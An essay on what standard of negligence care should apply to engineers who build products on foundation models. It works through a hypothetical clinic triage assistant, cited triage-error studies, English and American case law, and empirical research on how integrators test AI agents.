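# A Professional Standard of Care for Engineers Who Build on Foundation Models

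## What integrators do and what a standard of care is

A standard of care is the level of care that a person or firm must meet to avoid being found negligent. Courts have worked out standards for surgeons, architects and drivers over many decades. Engineers who build products on AI models trained by another company have no settled standard yet, although most AI products are now built this way. The care they owe to people their products may hurt depends first on what their work involves.

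### The supply chain

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can build into many products. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) coined the term, using "foundation" to convey that such a model is an unfinished common base for many systems, each of which someone still has to adapt to its task. Every product built on the model inherits its defects, but the firm that adapts the model can contain some of them. The same paper notes that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable in a product with suitable precautions. An injury can therefore begin in the model, in what a later firm did with it, or in a bad fit between the two.

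In a hypothetical case, a small software firm rents a foundation model and builds an assistant on it for a chain of clinics. The assistant answers patients' questions by text, flags urgent cases for the staff, and handles 200,000 conversations a year. In one conversation, it tells a patient that a dangerous symptom can wait, and the patient waits and is harmed. Six parties are in the chain that ends with that patient.

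| Role | What it does | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Provides the text, images or records that go into training | Publishers, websites, data brokers |
| Model provider | Trains the foundation model and supplies it to others | The AI company whose model the firm rents |
| Cloud host | Runs the model on its servers and sells access | The cloud company that bills the firm |
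| Integrator | Builds a product on the model and decides what it is for | The small software firm |
| Deployer | Uses the finished system in its own work | The clinic chain |
| User | Types the questions and reads the answers | The patient |

In real chains, one large company can be model provider, integrator and deployer at once, as Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. A hospital that builds its own assistant is both integrator and deployer. The AI Act has its own names and definitions for these roles. Companies also do not always have a contract with the company whose technology they use. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, describes integrators who have a contract with the cloud host but none with the company that trained the model. The patient in the example may have a contract only with the clinic.

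The error is realistic. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a patient with ischaemic heart disease who asked a model about chest tightness, poor sleep and anxiety. The model called the symptoms very consistent with anxiety and gave emergency advice only as a conditional, secondary point. Clinicians marked the answer as a triage mistake.

How often this happens is harder to establish. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health tool told emergency patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. That figure is a poor guide to what a clinic should expect, partly because the responses came from only four written cases about two conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The error rate also varied with the test format when *Evaluation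 format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four cases. It was 17% with the original exam-style format and 50% when the models answered freely, and every free-text error was advice to seek care the same day.

Newer models do better on some emergencies. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, tested six models in Chinese, and each told the patient to go to an emergency department in at least 93% of its responses to true emergencies. But two urologists judged 3.1% of all 900 responses dangerous. Even a low error rate can affect many patients when volume is high. If one clinic conversation in a hundred concerned an emergency, and the assistant handled 98% of those correctly, it would wrongly tell about 40 patients a year to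 wait.

### The integrator's decisions

The firm first chooses a model, and it can choose badly if it relies on a reassuring headline score. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test based on Nigerian primary care, included Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The model never advised sending an emergency patient home, so it looked perfect on a simple safety measure. But in 77 of 100 emergencies it advised same-day referral when the patient needed immediate referral, a delay likely to be fatal in bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis.

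The firm then writes the instructions, a standing text that the model receives with every conversation. Bad instructions can push a model into giving advice before it has asked what it needs to know. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on the same patient messages, first with no instruction and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The instruction raised the overall scores of ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained almost 19 points, but the number of urgent cases it failed to treat as urgent rose from 8 to 12 out of 51. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models given the instruction did so only a third of the time.

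This decision also includes the form of the answer, because an assistant that flags urgent cases has to sort each conversation into a category. On one asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but in 4 of 25 when it had to reply by choosing a letter. In their larger experiment, the letter format did slightly better, so an integrator cannot assume that either format is safer.

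A rented model does not come with the clinic's protocols or the patient's record, so the integrator connects them. Usually the system searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. One reason for doing so, according to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, is that models working from a prompt alone tend to make things up. The typical failure is a stale or missing document, as when the clinic tightens its rule on chest pain but the old rule stays in the store. Schnurr observes that such stores may change constantly, while a firm may fine-tune its model only once. Outside tools pose a similar problem because the operator of a web service may not know that a medical product depends on it.

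Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data to change its behaviour. A small firm may well skip it, but if the firm fine-tunes the model on old clinic conversations, nearly all of them about routine matters, it could teach the model to reassure people. Buying a model with medical training doesn't remove the worry. HuatuoGPT-o1, an open healthcare model, failed to recommend urgent care in 57% of urgent cases in the instructed half of the test by Hua and colleagues, the worst result of the eleven models. MedGemma, also a medical model, failed in 27%, and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 in 10%. The models differ in too many ways for these results to isolate the effect of medical training, but the results are enough to make "medical" a weak reason for choosing a model.

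Filters and human review are meant to catch the model's errors, but a filter can fail to trigger when it should. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with the case of a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. An integrator that connects test results to its assistant could therefore disable a safeguard without changing the safeguard itself.

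Human review can also miss errors. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), a simulation of busy outpatient departments, recommends that a senior nurse confirm every case that the AI rates critical or high. That rule alone would not help the patient in the clinic example, because the assistant rated the case as routine and the nurse would never see it. The paper also recommends an alert for anyone who has waited too long given their condition, and regular audits that compare the AI's ratings with what later happened to patients. Those two checks could identify patients whom the AI wrongly rated as routine.

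The way a firm releases an assistant affects how many people encounter its first mistakes. If the firm switches the assistant on in every clinic on the same morning, it exposes all the clinics to those mistakes at once. Bommasani and colleagues describe gradual release to a growing share of users as standard practice in large deployments. Medical researchers have been even more careful. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a Lancet study in which 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot while doctors watched the conversations live.

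After release, the firm has to keep monitoring the tool. Otherwise it may not notice that the model provider has updated the model and changed its answers, or that patients write differently from the test cases. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, rewrote patients' messages in a more emotional or colloquial tone. GPT-4o, an older model that had slightly outscored doctors on the plain versions, lost about 10 points of accuracy. Across all the rewrites, in cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same, the doctors' accuracy changed by less than one point, while the five models lost between 1 and 14 points. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) lists measurable risks that a firm can monitor, including missed urgency, too few questions, patients who rely on the tool too much and unclear points of clinician oversight.

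### Negligence, strict liability and regulation

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on who is liable in England and Wales when AI causes unintended harm. The statement does not bind judges, but Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that courts have widely cited the group's earlier statements. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the statement concludes that existing law is adequate for such cases. Contracts will settle most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and negligence will be the main framework where no contract applies. An AI system has no legal personality, so any claim has to name a person or a company.

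To win in negligence against the software firm, the patient must prove four things. American courts ask for essentially the same four.

- Duty: the law required the firm to take care for people in the patient's position.
- Breach: the firm fell below the standard of care.
- Causation: with proper care, the patient would have escaped the injury. The claim fails if earlier treatment would have made no difference.
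- Damage: the patient suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates and that the firm could have foreseen. A wrong answer that hurts nobody gives no claim.

The standard of care is used to decide whether there was a breach, and a wrong answer alone does not prove one. The court looks at which model the firm picked and why, what it tested, and who reviewed the conversations. A&O Shearman expects judges to consider model selection and testing alongside industry guidance and expert evidence. If the firm did all of this well and its product still gave a terrible answer, the patient would lose the negligence claim. Records also matter for causation, because an English court can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep them left the cause uncertain.

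Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and the producer generally cannot avoid liability by showing that it was careful. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 will generally apply to AI only where it is part of a physical product, such as a vehicle, so it probably does not cover a text assistant that the firm supplies as an online service.

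Under regulation such as the EU AI Act, a legislature sets duties in advance, and an authority enforces them with fines or orders to withdraw a product, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The fines go to the state, so an injured patient still needs a claim in negligence, product liability or contract to get compensation.

### The firm and the engineer

Even if one engineer at the software firm wrote the instruction that led the assistant to skip its questions, the patient's lawyers would almost certainly sue the firm. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, and the firm is more likely than the engineer to have insurance and money. The case is also easier to prove, because the patient can point to the firm's choices as a whole without having to show who was at fault among those who chose the model, wrote the instructions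 and approved the release.

English law still holds an employed engineer who carelessly causes injury personally liable alongside the employer, though few claimants have reason to sue the engineer. A self-employed engineer is more exposed, because a client is not ordinarily liable for an independent contractor's negligence. For employees, the pressure to take care comes mostly from the employer. A doctor who gave the same advice as the assistant could face a claim and also lose the right to practise. Engineers don't face that second penalty because they need no such permission to work.

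### Three ways to fix the standard

Courts could set the standard of care case by case. Years after an injury, a court would hear experts and decide what a reasonable integrator would have done, based on either its own view or the profession's accepted practice. The decision would rest on the facts of a real injury, but it would come too late to help the patient, and only if somebody sued and refused to settle.

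A code of practice would come earlier. Engineers' associations, regulators or standards bodies would write down what an integrator should do, such as test urgent cases in patients' own words and have a nurse sample the conversations that the assistant did not flag. A voluntary code has no legal force of its own, but a contract can require compliance with it and a court can use it as evidence of reasonable care. It is hard to agree on the contents and keep them current. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues found that professional norms were underdeveloped, with no agreement even on when a model was safe to release.

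Licensing would be the strictest option because it would forbid certain work to anyone without official permission. The state could license firms, individual engineers or both, and could withdraw the licence after serious misconduct. A personal licence would give engineers something of their own to lose, even after they changed employers. Licensing would also require a definition of the work it covers, which is hard to write when a clinic manager with no software training can write instructions for a rented model in an afternoon and put the result in front of patients.

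## Reasonable care or the profession's own custom

Suppose the software firm in the clinic example admits that it chose a well-reviewed model, tried it on a few dozen exam-style questions and switched it on. The court must still decide whether that was enough. Under ordinary reasonable care, the default for drivers, shopkeepers and most businesses, the court decides for itself what a reasonable firm would have done. Under customary care, which applies to doctors and some other professionals, the court looks to what competent members of the profession accept as proper. If most integrators test as little as this firm did, the firm could meet the standard of customary care and still fall short of reasonable care.

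### Weighing cost against risk

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from an American case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a New York pier and sank after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines. The barge's keeper had been ashore for 21 hours. Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, held that the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss, because a keeper should have been aboard during working hours. The judge put his reasoning as algebra. A firm must take a precaution if

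B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so in practice the comparison is between what a precaution costs and how much expected harm it prevents.

Under the earlier assumptions, the clinic assistant wrongly tells about 40 patients a year to wait. Suppose four of those errors are serious, with an average loss of $100,000 each, and a test programme costing $60,000 a year would reduce the number of serious errors from four to one.

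| | Serious errors a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 4 | $400,000 |
| With the programme | 1 | $100,000 |
| Harm prevented | 3 | $300,000 |

The programme prevents five times as much harm as it costs, so a firm that skipped it was careless. Nobody would know these figures exactly, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. The programme would still be worth its cost if each serious error cost only a little over $20,000, or if testing prevented one serious error a year instead of three.

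The formula also limits the duty. If a second programme cost $150,000 and halved the remaining risk, it would prevent only $50,000 of harm, and the firm could reasonably decline it. The duty also depends on how many patients use the assistant. With a tenth as many, the original programme would still cost $60,000 but prevent only $30,000 of harm, so the firm would owe its patients a cheaper precaution instead.

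Courts rarely put numbers on these factors. English judges weigh them more loosely, along with the usefulness of the activity, and do not always treat cost as decisive. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside a ground. The House of Lords found for the club because the chance of such an accident was so small. But Lord Reid added that if a club could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. By that reasoning, a firm that knew its assistant often missed heart attacks could not defend itself by proving that every fix was too expensive, and would have to keep the assistant off the market.

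### When a whole industry is careless

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, the crews would have heard the storm warnings in time, but the tugs' owner had not supplied any and the crews' own sets were broken. Only one line on that coast equipped its tugs with radios.

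In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs unseaworthy for lacking working radio receivers, even though tugs did not generally carry them. A suitable receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable if the crew maintained it. Hand reasoned that common practice is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

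Like the tug owners, integrators have useful precautions available but no settled habit of taking them. Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that an AI developer cannot escape liability by meeting industry standards if the whole industry takes too little care. He adds that ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, even for an unpaid hobbyist. But reasonable developers need not adopt cutting-edge research that few people use in practice. A court could therefore expect the clinic firm to test urgent cases in patients' own words, but not to use a method that researchers published a month before the release.

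### How courts judge doctors and engineers

John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy in a London hospital. His doctor had given him no muscle relaxant and had not restrained him, and doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. English judges have since applied the test to other people who profess a special skill, including engineers.

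In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords limited the test. A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after his breathing failed and no doctor came. The hospital argued that the doctor would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and an expert supported that choice. The Lords held that a judge need not accept a professional opinion merely because respectable experts hold it. The opinion must have a logical basis, and the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and the boy's family lost.

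The traditional American rule for doctors is more deferential. According to Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024), jurors may decide only whether the doctor departed from customary practice, not whether the custom itself was sound. The patient normally needs an expert witness to prove what the custom is, and following a minority school of thought can be enough to avoid liability. In many states, the patient cannot start a lawsuit without a certificate from a member of the profession that the claim has merit. In return, professionals cannot use a contract to waive malpractice liability. Choi also insists that customary care is not inherently stricter or more lenient than reasonable care, since a profession may demand more or less of its members than a jury would.

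*Klein v. Catalano* (1982), a case about an architect, contains a much-quoted statement of the reasoning for engineers. The highest court in Massachusetts held the architect to the ordinary skill of the profession and refused to imply a guarantee of a satisfactory result. The court reasoned that architects, doctors, engineers and lawyers practise inexact sciences and have to allow for factors that nobody can measure precisely. An integrator could make the same argument about a model whose advice changes when a patient rewords the question.

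That argument has weakened, however. Choi notes that American courts have "deprofessionalized" architects and engineers by second-guessing their experts and applying ordinary reasonable care. Even doctors now get less deference. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court stopped using *Bolam* to decide which risks a doctor must disclose to a patient. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, approved a text on medical malpractice that moves from strict reliance on custom towards reasonable care. An integrator who asked to be judged by customary care would be seeking a privilege that courts are already narrowing.

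### Choi's three conditions

Customary care needs a justification, because it lets a group of people help to write the rule that judges them. Choi's answer, which he first developed for software in 2020, is that courts should defer to an occupation when it meets three conditions:

- Inexact judgement: the science is uncertain, so practitioners must rely heavily on their own judgement.
- Serious risk: because of that uncertainty, bad outcomes happen even to competent practitioners.
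- Essential service: society needs the work done even though it sometimes goes badly.

The list does not include degrees, licences or codes of ethics. Choi points out that courts first judged doctors by their profession's own custom when medicine had little prestige and doctors fought among themselves. Some patients die whatever the doctor does, and jurors who see only the death find it too easy to blame the doctor. Without some protection for doctors, people might lose faith in an essential service.

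In his view, software developers meet all three conditions. An engineer who tests a steel beam at several loads can infer its strength at the loads in between. Software tests don't allow that inference because software can fail at any point along any path through the code, and the number of paths grows so fast that nobody can test them all. Developers have argued for decades about which methods are safest without settling the matter, and society has come to depend on their work.

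Choi finds the case for AI developers closer. They pick many settings by trial and error, which points towards professional treatment, but they pick from a fairly narrow range. They can also hold back part of their data and measure how often the finished model is wrong, which gives a court more objective evidence of care than software testing usually does. Serious errors are unavoidable even in competent work. AI failed only the essential-service condition. In early 2024, Choi saw most AI services as dispensable improvements to existing services.

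Choi compares AI with early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute classed flying as an ultrahazardous activity because pilots could not fully control their aircraft, crashes did great damage, and flying was neither common nor essential. Operators therefore faced strict liability, and he favours the same for AI in the near term. Once society comes to rely on AI, he wants courts to apply reasonable care where experts can agree on a baseline and customary care where they cannot.

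Choi is less firm in his later article, where he calls customary care "arguably" the better fit for AI because practices change quickly and differ between firms and uses. He treats strict liability as the natural choice for critics who think AI is not ready for public release. Strict liability is supposed to push firms to use what they know about preventing harm, but Choi argues that it works only as a penalty if developers do not know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost.

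Choi's analysis in *AI Malpractice* also concerns people who train models, which integrators mostly don't do. His argument for treating developers as professionals applies in full to the clinic firm's conventional software, such as the link to the patient's record. It applies less to sorting conversations into urgent and routine, because the firm can test the assistant on cases that doctors have already classified and count the emergencies it misses. The assistant's free-text advice falls in between. Choi concedes that the quality of generated text is harder and more expensive for developers to measure, and that systems often do worse in real use than in tests.

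### Why American courts rejected software malpractice

American plaintiffs have sued for "computer malpractice" since the 1970s, mostly without success. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a company complained that its new computer system did not do what the seller had promised. The federal judge refused to create a new tort, saying that technical complexity and importance to business did not justify greater liability. In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), another federal judge in New Jersey held that computer consultants were not professionals because their occupation lacked the usual marks of a profession, such as licensing and professional discipline.

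Choi thinks both lines of reasoning are mistaken. The *Chatlos* judge treated malpractice as a heavier duty, when it is a different way of measuring care. The test in the hospital case depends on credentials that medicine lacked when courts began to defer to doctors. At least one appeals court has ruled differently. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), it upheld a verdict against the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney for choosing an unsuitable computer system for a client, and measured the firm's work against professional guidelines the firm had adopted.

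The judges were reluctant largely because the losses were purely financial. The typical plaintiff was a business that had signed a contract and lost money. American courts usually dismiss negligence claims for such losses and leave the parties to their contract. As Choi notes, that rule does not apply to professional malpractice. If the judges had treated these claims as malpractice, business customers could have escaped limits on liability that they had agreed to.

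An injured patient doesn't need to show that software engineers are professionals, because ordinary negligence already covers bodily harm. But an integrator that wanted an American court to judge it by the custom of its trade would first have to persuade the court that building software is a profession, and most judges who have considered the question have said it is not.

### The case for ordinary negligence

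In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability when foundation models cause harm, against the many scholars who prefer strict liability. Negligence has the advantage of covering any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of injury, including a company's internal use of a model or its failure to prevent a model's theft. Product liability applies only when somebody sells or distributes a product.

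He also thinks that strict liability would suppress useful technology. A developer that releases a model for finding security flaws would have to pay for every attack the model made possible but would receive little of what the model saved everyone else. Under negligence, a court can count those wider benefits when it decides whether the release was reasonable. This argument is weaker for the clinic assistant, because the clinics pay the firm for most of the benefit, so it already has a good reason to supply the assistant.

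His argument about bankruptcy applies better to small integrators. Suppose the software firm has $2 million and no insurance, and one fault could injure many patients at once. A safeguard would reduce the worst-case loss from $20 million to $5 million. Under strict liability, either loss would bankrupt the firm, so the safeguard would save it nothing in the worst case. Under negligence, a court might find that the firm took reasonable care because it used the safeguard, and then the firm would owe nothing.

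The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that negligence cannot deal with behaviour that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court could not name any precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model despite such a risk can be the careless act. Pennsylvania's highest court took that view of medicines in 2014, when it held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also searched for an AI company that had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unforeseeable, and found none. In the cases he read, the companies said they had taken reasonable precautions. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety evaluation into a week, and the company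 answered that its testing had been thorough.

Weil also objects that injured people would struggle to prove causation when the carelessness was a failure to test. With the figures above, the patient has a good case, since the programme would have prevented three of the four serious errors. But suppose the programme cut the errors only from four to three. Reasonable care would still require it, because it would prevent $100,000 of harm for $60,000. Yet there would be only a 25% chance that it would have prevented any one patient's injury, so every injured patient would lose under the ordinary standard of proof.

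Ramakrishnan answers that American courts often relax the standard for proving causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. English courts make such exceptions more sparingly, so the law there could require a small improvement in safety and still make it very hard to sue over its absence.

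### The malfunction rule

Proving carelessness is expensive when the evidence is inside the company and most people who understand it have worked for the industry or depend on it for access. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that if a model behaves in an obviously flawed way, the injured person should be able to put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still find for the developer. Under a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

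The idea builds on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a court infer negligence from the kind of accident that rarely happens without negligence. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of a malfunction: behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, behaviour that violates a clear public expectation of safety, or behaviour that goes against the developer's own specific intentions. His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that endorses a psychotic user's delusions.

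Such a rule would not cover most triage errors. An experienced nurse could also mistake a heart patient's tight chest for anxiety, so that error alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The rule would fit better if the assistant told a patient with crushing chest pain and a numb left arm to rest until Monday. Even then, the inference might apply to the model provider as much as to the firm that wrote the instructions. Ramakrishnan designed the rule for foundation model developers, so a court would need a further reason to apply it to an integrator.

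The rule would also be in tension with customary care. A patient suing a professional normally needs an expert to describe the profession's practice, and Ramakrishnan wants to spare victims of obvious failures the expense of hiring one. Choi allows an exception for practices so plainly unacceptable that no expert is necessary, but his exception concerns the developer's conduct, while Ramakrishnan's rule starts from the model's behavior.

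### Test results as evidence against the firm

Any form of liability can make a company reluctant to look for problems. If the clinic firm runs its $60,000 programme and finds that the assistant misses certain heart attacks, the patient's lawyers can demand the report. It would help them prove that the assistant caused the harm and that the firm knew of the danger, and in the United States such knowledge can lead to punitive damages. English courts award those only in narrow circumstances, so firms in England have less reason to avoid looking.

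Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in liability law, because society depends on AI companies to discover the risks of their own products. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but American regulators can force them to test and report. He does not think strict liability would help, because a firm that pays whenever its product causes harm has even more reason to avoid evidence linking the two. Under negligence, a good record of testing is at least a defence. He proposes that regulators check, before anything goes wrong, whether developers are investigating risks properly. He also suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that fail to look for harm or to disclose it.

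Ordinary reasonable care already provides part of that remedy for an integrator. Given these figures, a court can find the integrator careless for not testing, so ignorance doesn't protect it. A customary standard gives an ignorant firm more protection, because if hardly anyone in the trade tests, a firm that doesn't test has followed the custom and has no damaging report in its files.

### Could integrators set the bar too low?

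The main objection to customary care is that it would let a young field excuse its own bad habits. Rebecca Crootof uses OpenAI as an example in her review of Choi's article for Jotwell, a journal about recent legal scholarship. In 2023 the company published a list of ways people could misuse its model, along with its attempts to prevent that misuse. A jury applying reasonable care could find those attempts inadequate. Under customary care, OpenAI could reply that it had done more than most similar companies, which might be enough because the industry had no norms for responsible release. The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* could have made the same reply, because all but one of the lines on that coast sent out tugs without radios.

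Choi has a partial answer. Experts would have to testify in public about what their industry really does, which could embarrass firms into improving. Courts could still condemn the worst practices, and he suggests compiling a list of them, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity. Voluntary codes of ethics would also gain legal force if most developers followed them. But these benefits arrive slowly and do little for a patient who is hurt while the custom is still poor.

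Courts have occasionally held even doctors negligent for following their profession's custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had followed the universal practice of not testing patients under 40, because the disease was rare at that age. Washington State's highest court held them negligent anyway because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, but few other American courts followed its decision.

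*Bolitho* gives English judges a more regular way to intervene. If several respectable integrators testified that they never test urgent cases themselves because the model provider publishes good scores, a judge could ask whether they had compared the cost of testing with the harm it would prevent. If testing cost about $60,000 and would prevent about $300,000 in harm, their opinion would have no logical basis. So when the risk is measurable, the English test can come close to the Hand formula.

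The protection is patchy, though, because judges seldom use *Bolitho* to reject a practice, and the body of opinion behind a practice can be tiny. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted the views of a small group of specialist spinal surgeons although more than a thousand other surgeons worked in the wider field. A court might likewise accept the practice of a handful of careless integrators if they seemed responsible in other respects.

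The objection is therefore strong enough to rule out customary care as the general standard for integrators, at least until they have customs worth following. Courts could still defer to the profession on particular questions. Crootof points out that courts need not choose one standard for all AI work, and that they already judge some medical mistakes by ordinary care, such as a pharmacist handing over the wrong drug. A court can judge for itself whether the clinic firm tested properly for missed emergencies, because they can be counted. It has less basis for judging whether the assistant should have asked two questions or five before giving advice, so it could reasonably listen to people who build such systems for a living.

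## Current practice and existing rules for bought-in components

An expert witness telling a court what integrators normally do before a release could draw on some research. Most of it concerns agents, systems in which a model chooses its own steps and uses tools such as a search engine or a database. Banks and medical device makers have relied on parts made by others for much longer, and regulators have already decided what to expect of these firms.

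### What integrators test

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, collected the tests from 39 open-source toolkits for building agents and 439 applications built with them. They manually sorted a sample by the part of the system each test checked. More than 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, which behave the same way every time. Less than 5% went into the model's planning, and prompts, the written instructions to the model, appeared in about 1% of tests. A firm that tested its clinic assistant this way would check that the patient's record loads, but not whether a new sentence in the prompt makes the assistant miss heart attacks.

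Hasan and colleagues' method could make testing practice look worse or better than it is. They counted only Python files whose names began with "test_", so a team that kept its test cases in a spreadsheet would seem to have none. But they also excluded 705 of 1,144 otherwise suitable applications for having fewer than two such files, which left the better-tested ones.

In a later, broader study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects, including their evaluation scripts and safety controls. Of these, 137 had conventional tests, and 78 had some kind of evaluation, benchmark or deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave. Only eight tested for attacks such as prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or document gives the model new instructions. Developers were much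 more likely to restrict what the model could do. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 137 had an approval or authorisation step. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a control existed but did not check that it worked.

The tests that do exist can be thin. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied the code in ten large agents that receives the model's output and acts on it. In the clinic assistant, this code would turn the model's word "urgent" into an alert on a nurse's screen. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines of this code. When the researchers planted small artificial faults in it, the tests caught about a third.

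Coverage varied widely between agents. One agent's tests ran 93% of these lines and another's ran 5%, so thorough testing is possible even though few teams do it. It is also worth doing, because a test generator that Xiong and colleagues built found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, 88 of them previously unknown. A court would not expect a firm to use such a new tool, but it could ask why the firm never tested the code that raises the alarm. However, Xiong and colleagues found that such tests are hard to set up.

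Open-source projects show little of what companies do in private. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in early 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap*, most of whom built products on models they accessed over the internet. Twelve started with "vibe checks", informal trials judged by feel. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and fifteen worked with subject experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. None ran a full suite of standard benchmarks on a product. Eleven were trying to turn their improvised checks into repeatable tests, but most of them had not got as far as they wanted.

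Some of the teams had results they could not use, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the document search or the model. That would be a poor excuse for the clinic firm, because if it knew that its assistant missed emergencies, it could narrow the assistant's job or switch it off without finding the cause.

Informal testing also happens at large firms. Van der Maden and colleagues cite research by Nahar and colleagues at Microsoft, with 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their evaluation effort on manual testing and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

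*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 systems in use or on trial. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons of two versions on live users. In the survey, 74% had people check the system's output, although only 31 respondents answered that question. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own contacts and projects that had reached real users, so ordinary practice may be weaker.

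These teams could reasonably deny being careless, because a person was usually in a position to catch the model's errors before they caused harm. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and about half of the systems served the company's own staff. The clinic firm cannot make the same defense, because patients read the assistant's advice before anybody has checked it. It could copy a team in the study that automates insurance approvals. That team uses a second model to score each response, and experts review the doubtful responses and a random sample of those that looked safe. The random sample matters most for a clinic, because a response that misses an emergency looks safe.

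Across the studies, practitioners rely on people noticing problems and rarely write down in advance what the model must get right. A court need not accept this custom as reasonable, and claimants can cite the minority in each sample who did much more than the rest.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

The defence a firm might offer, that an engineer reviewed every change to the product, is weakening as AI writes more of the code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

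| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total volume of changes tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. About 50% of all changes were still approved without comment, so much of the remaining human review may have involved little more than clicking to approve.

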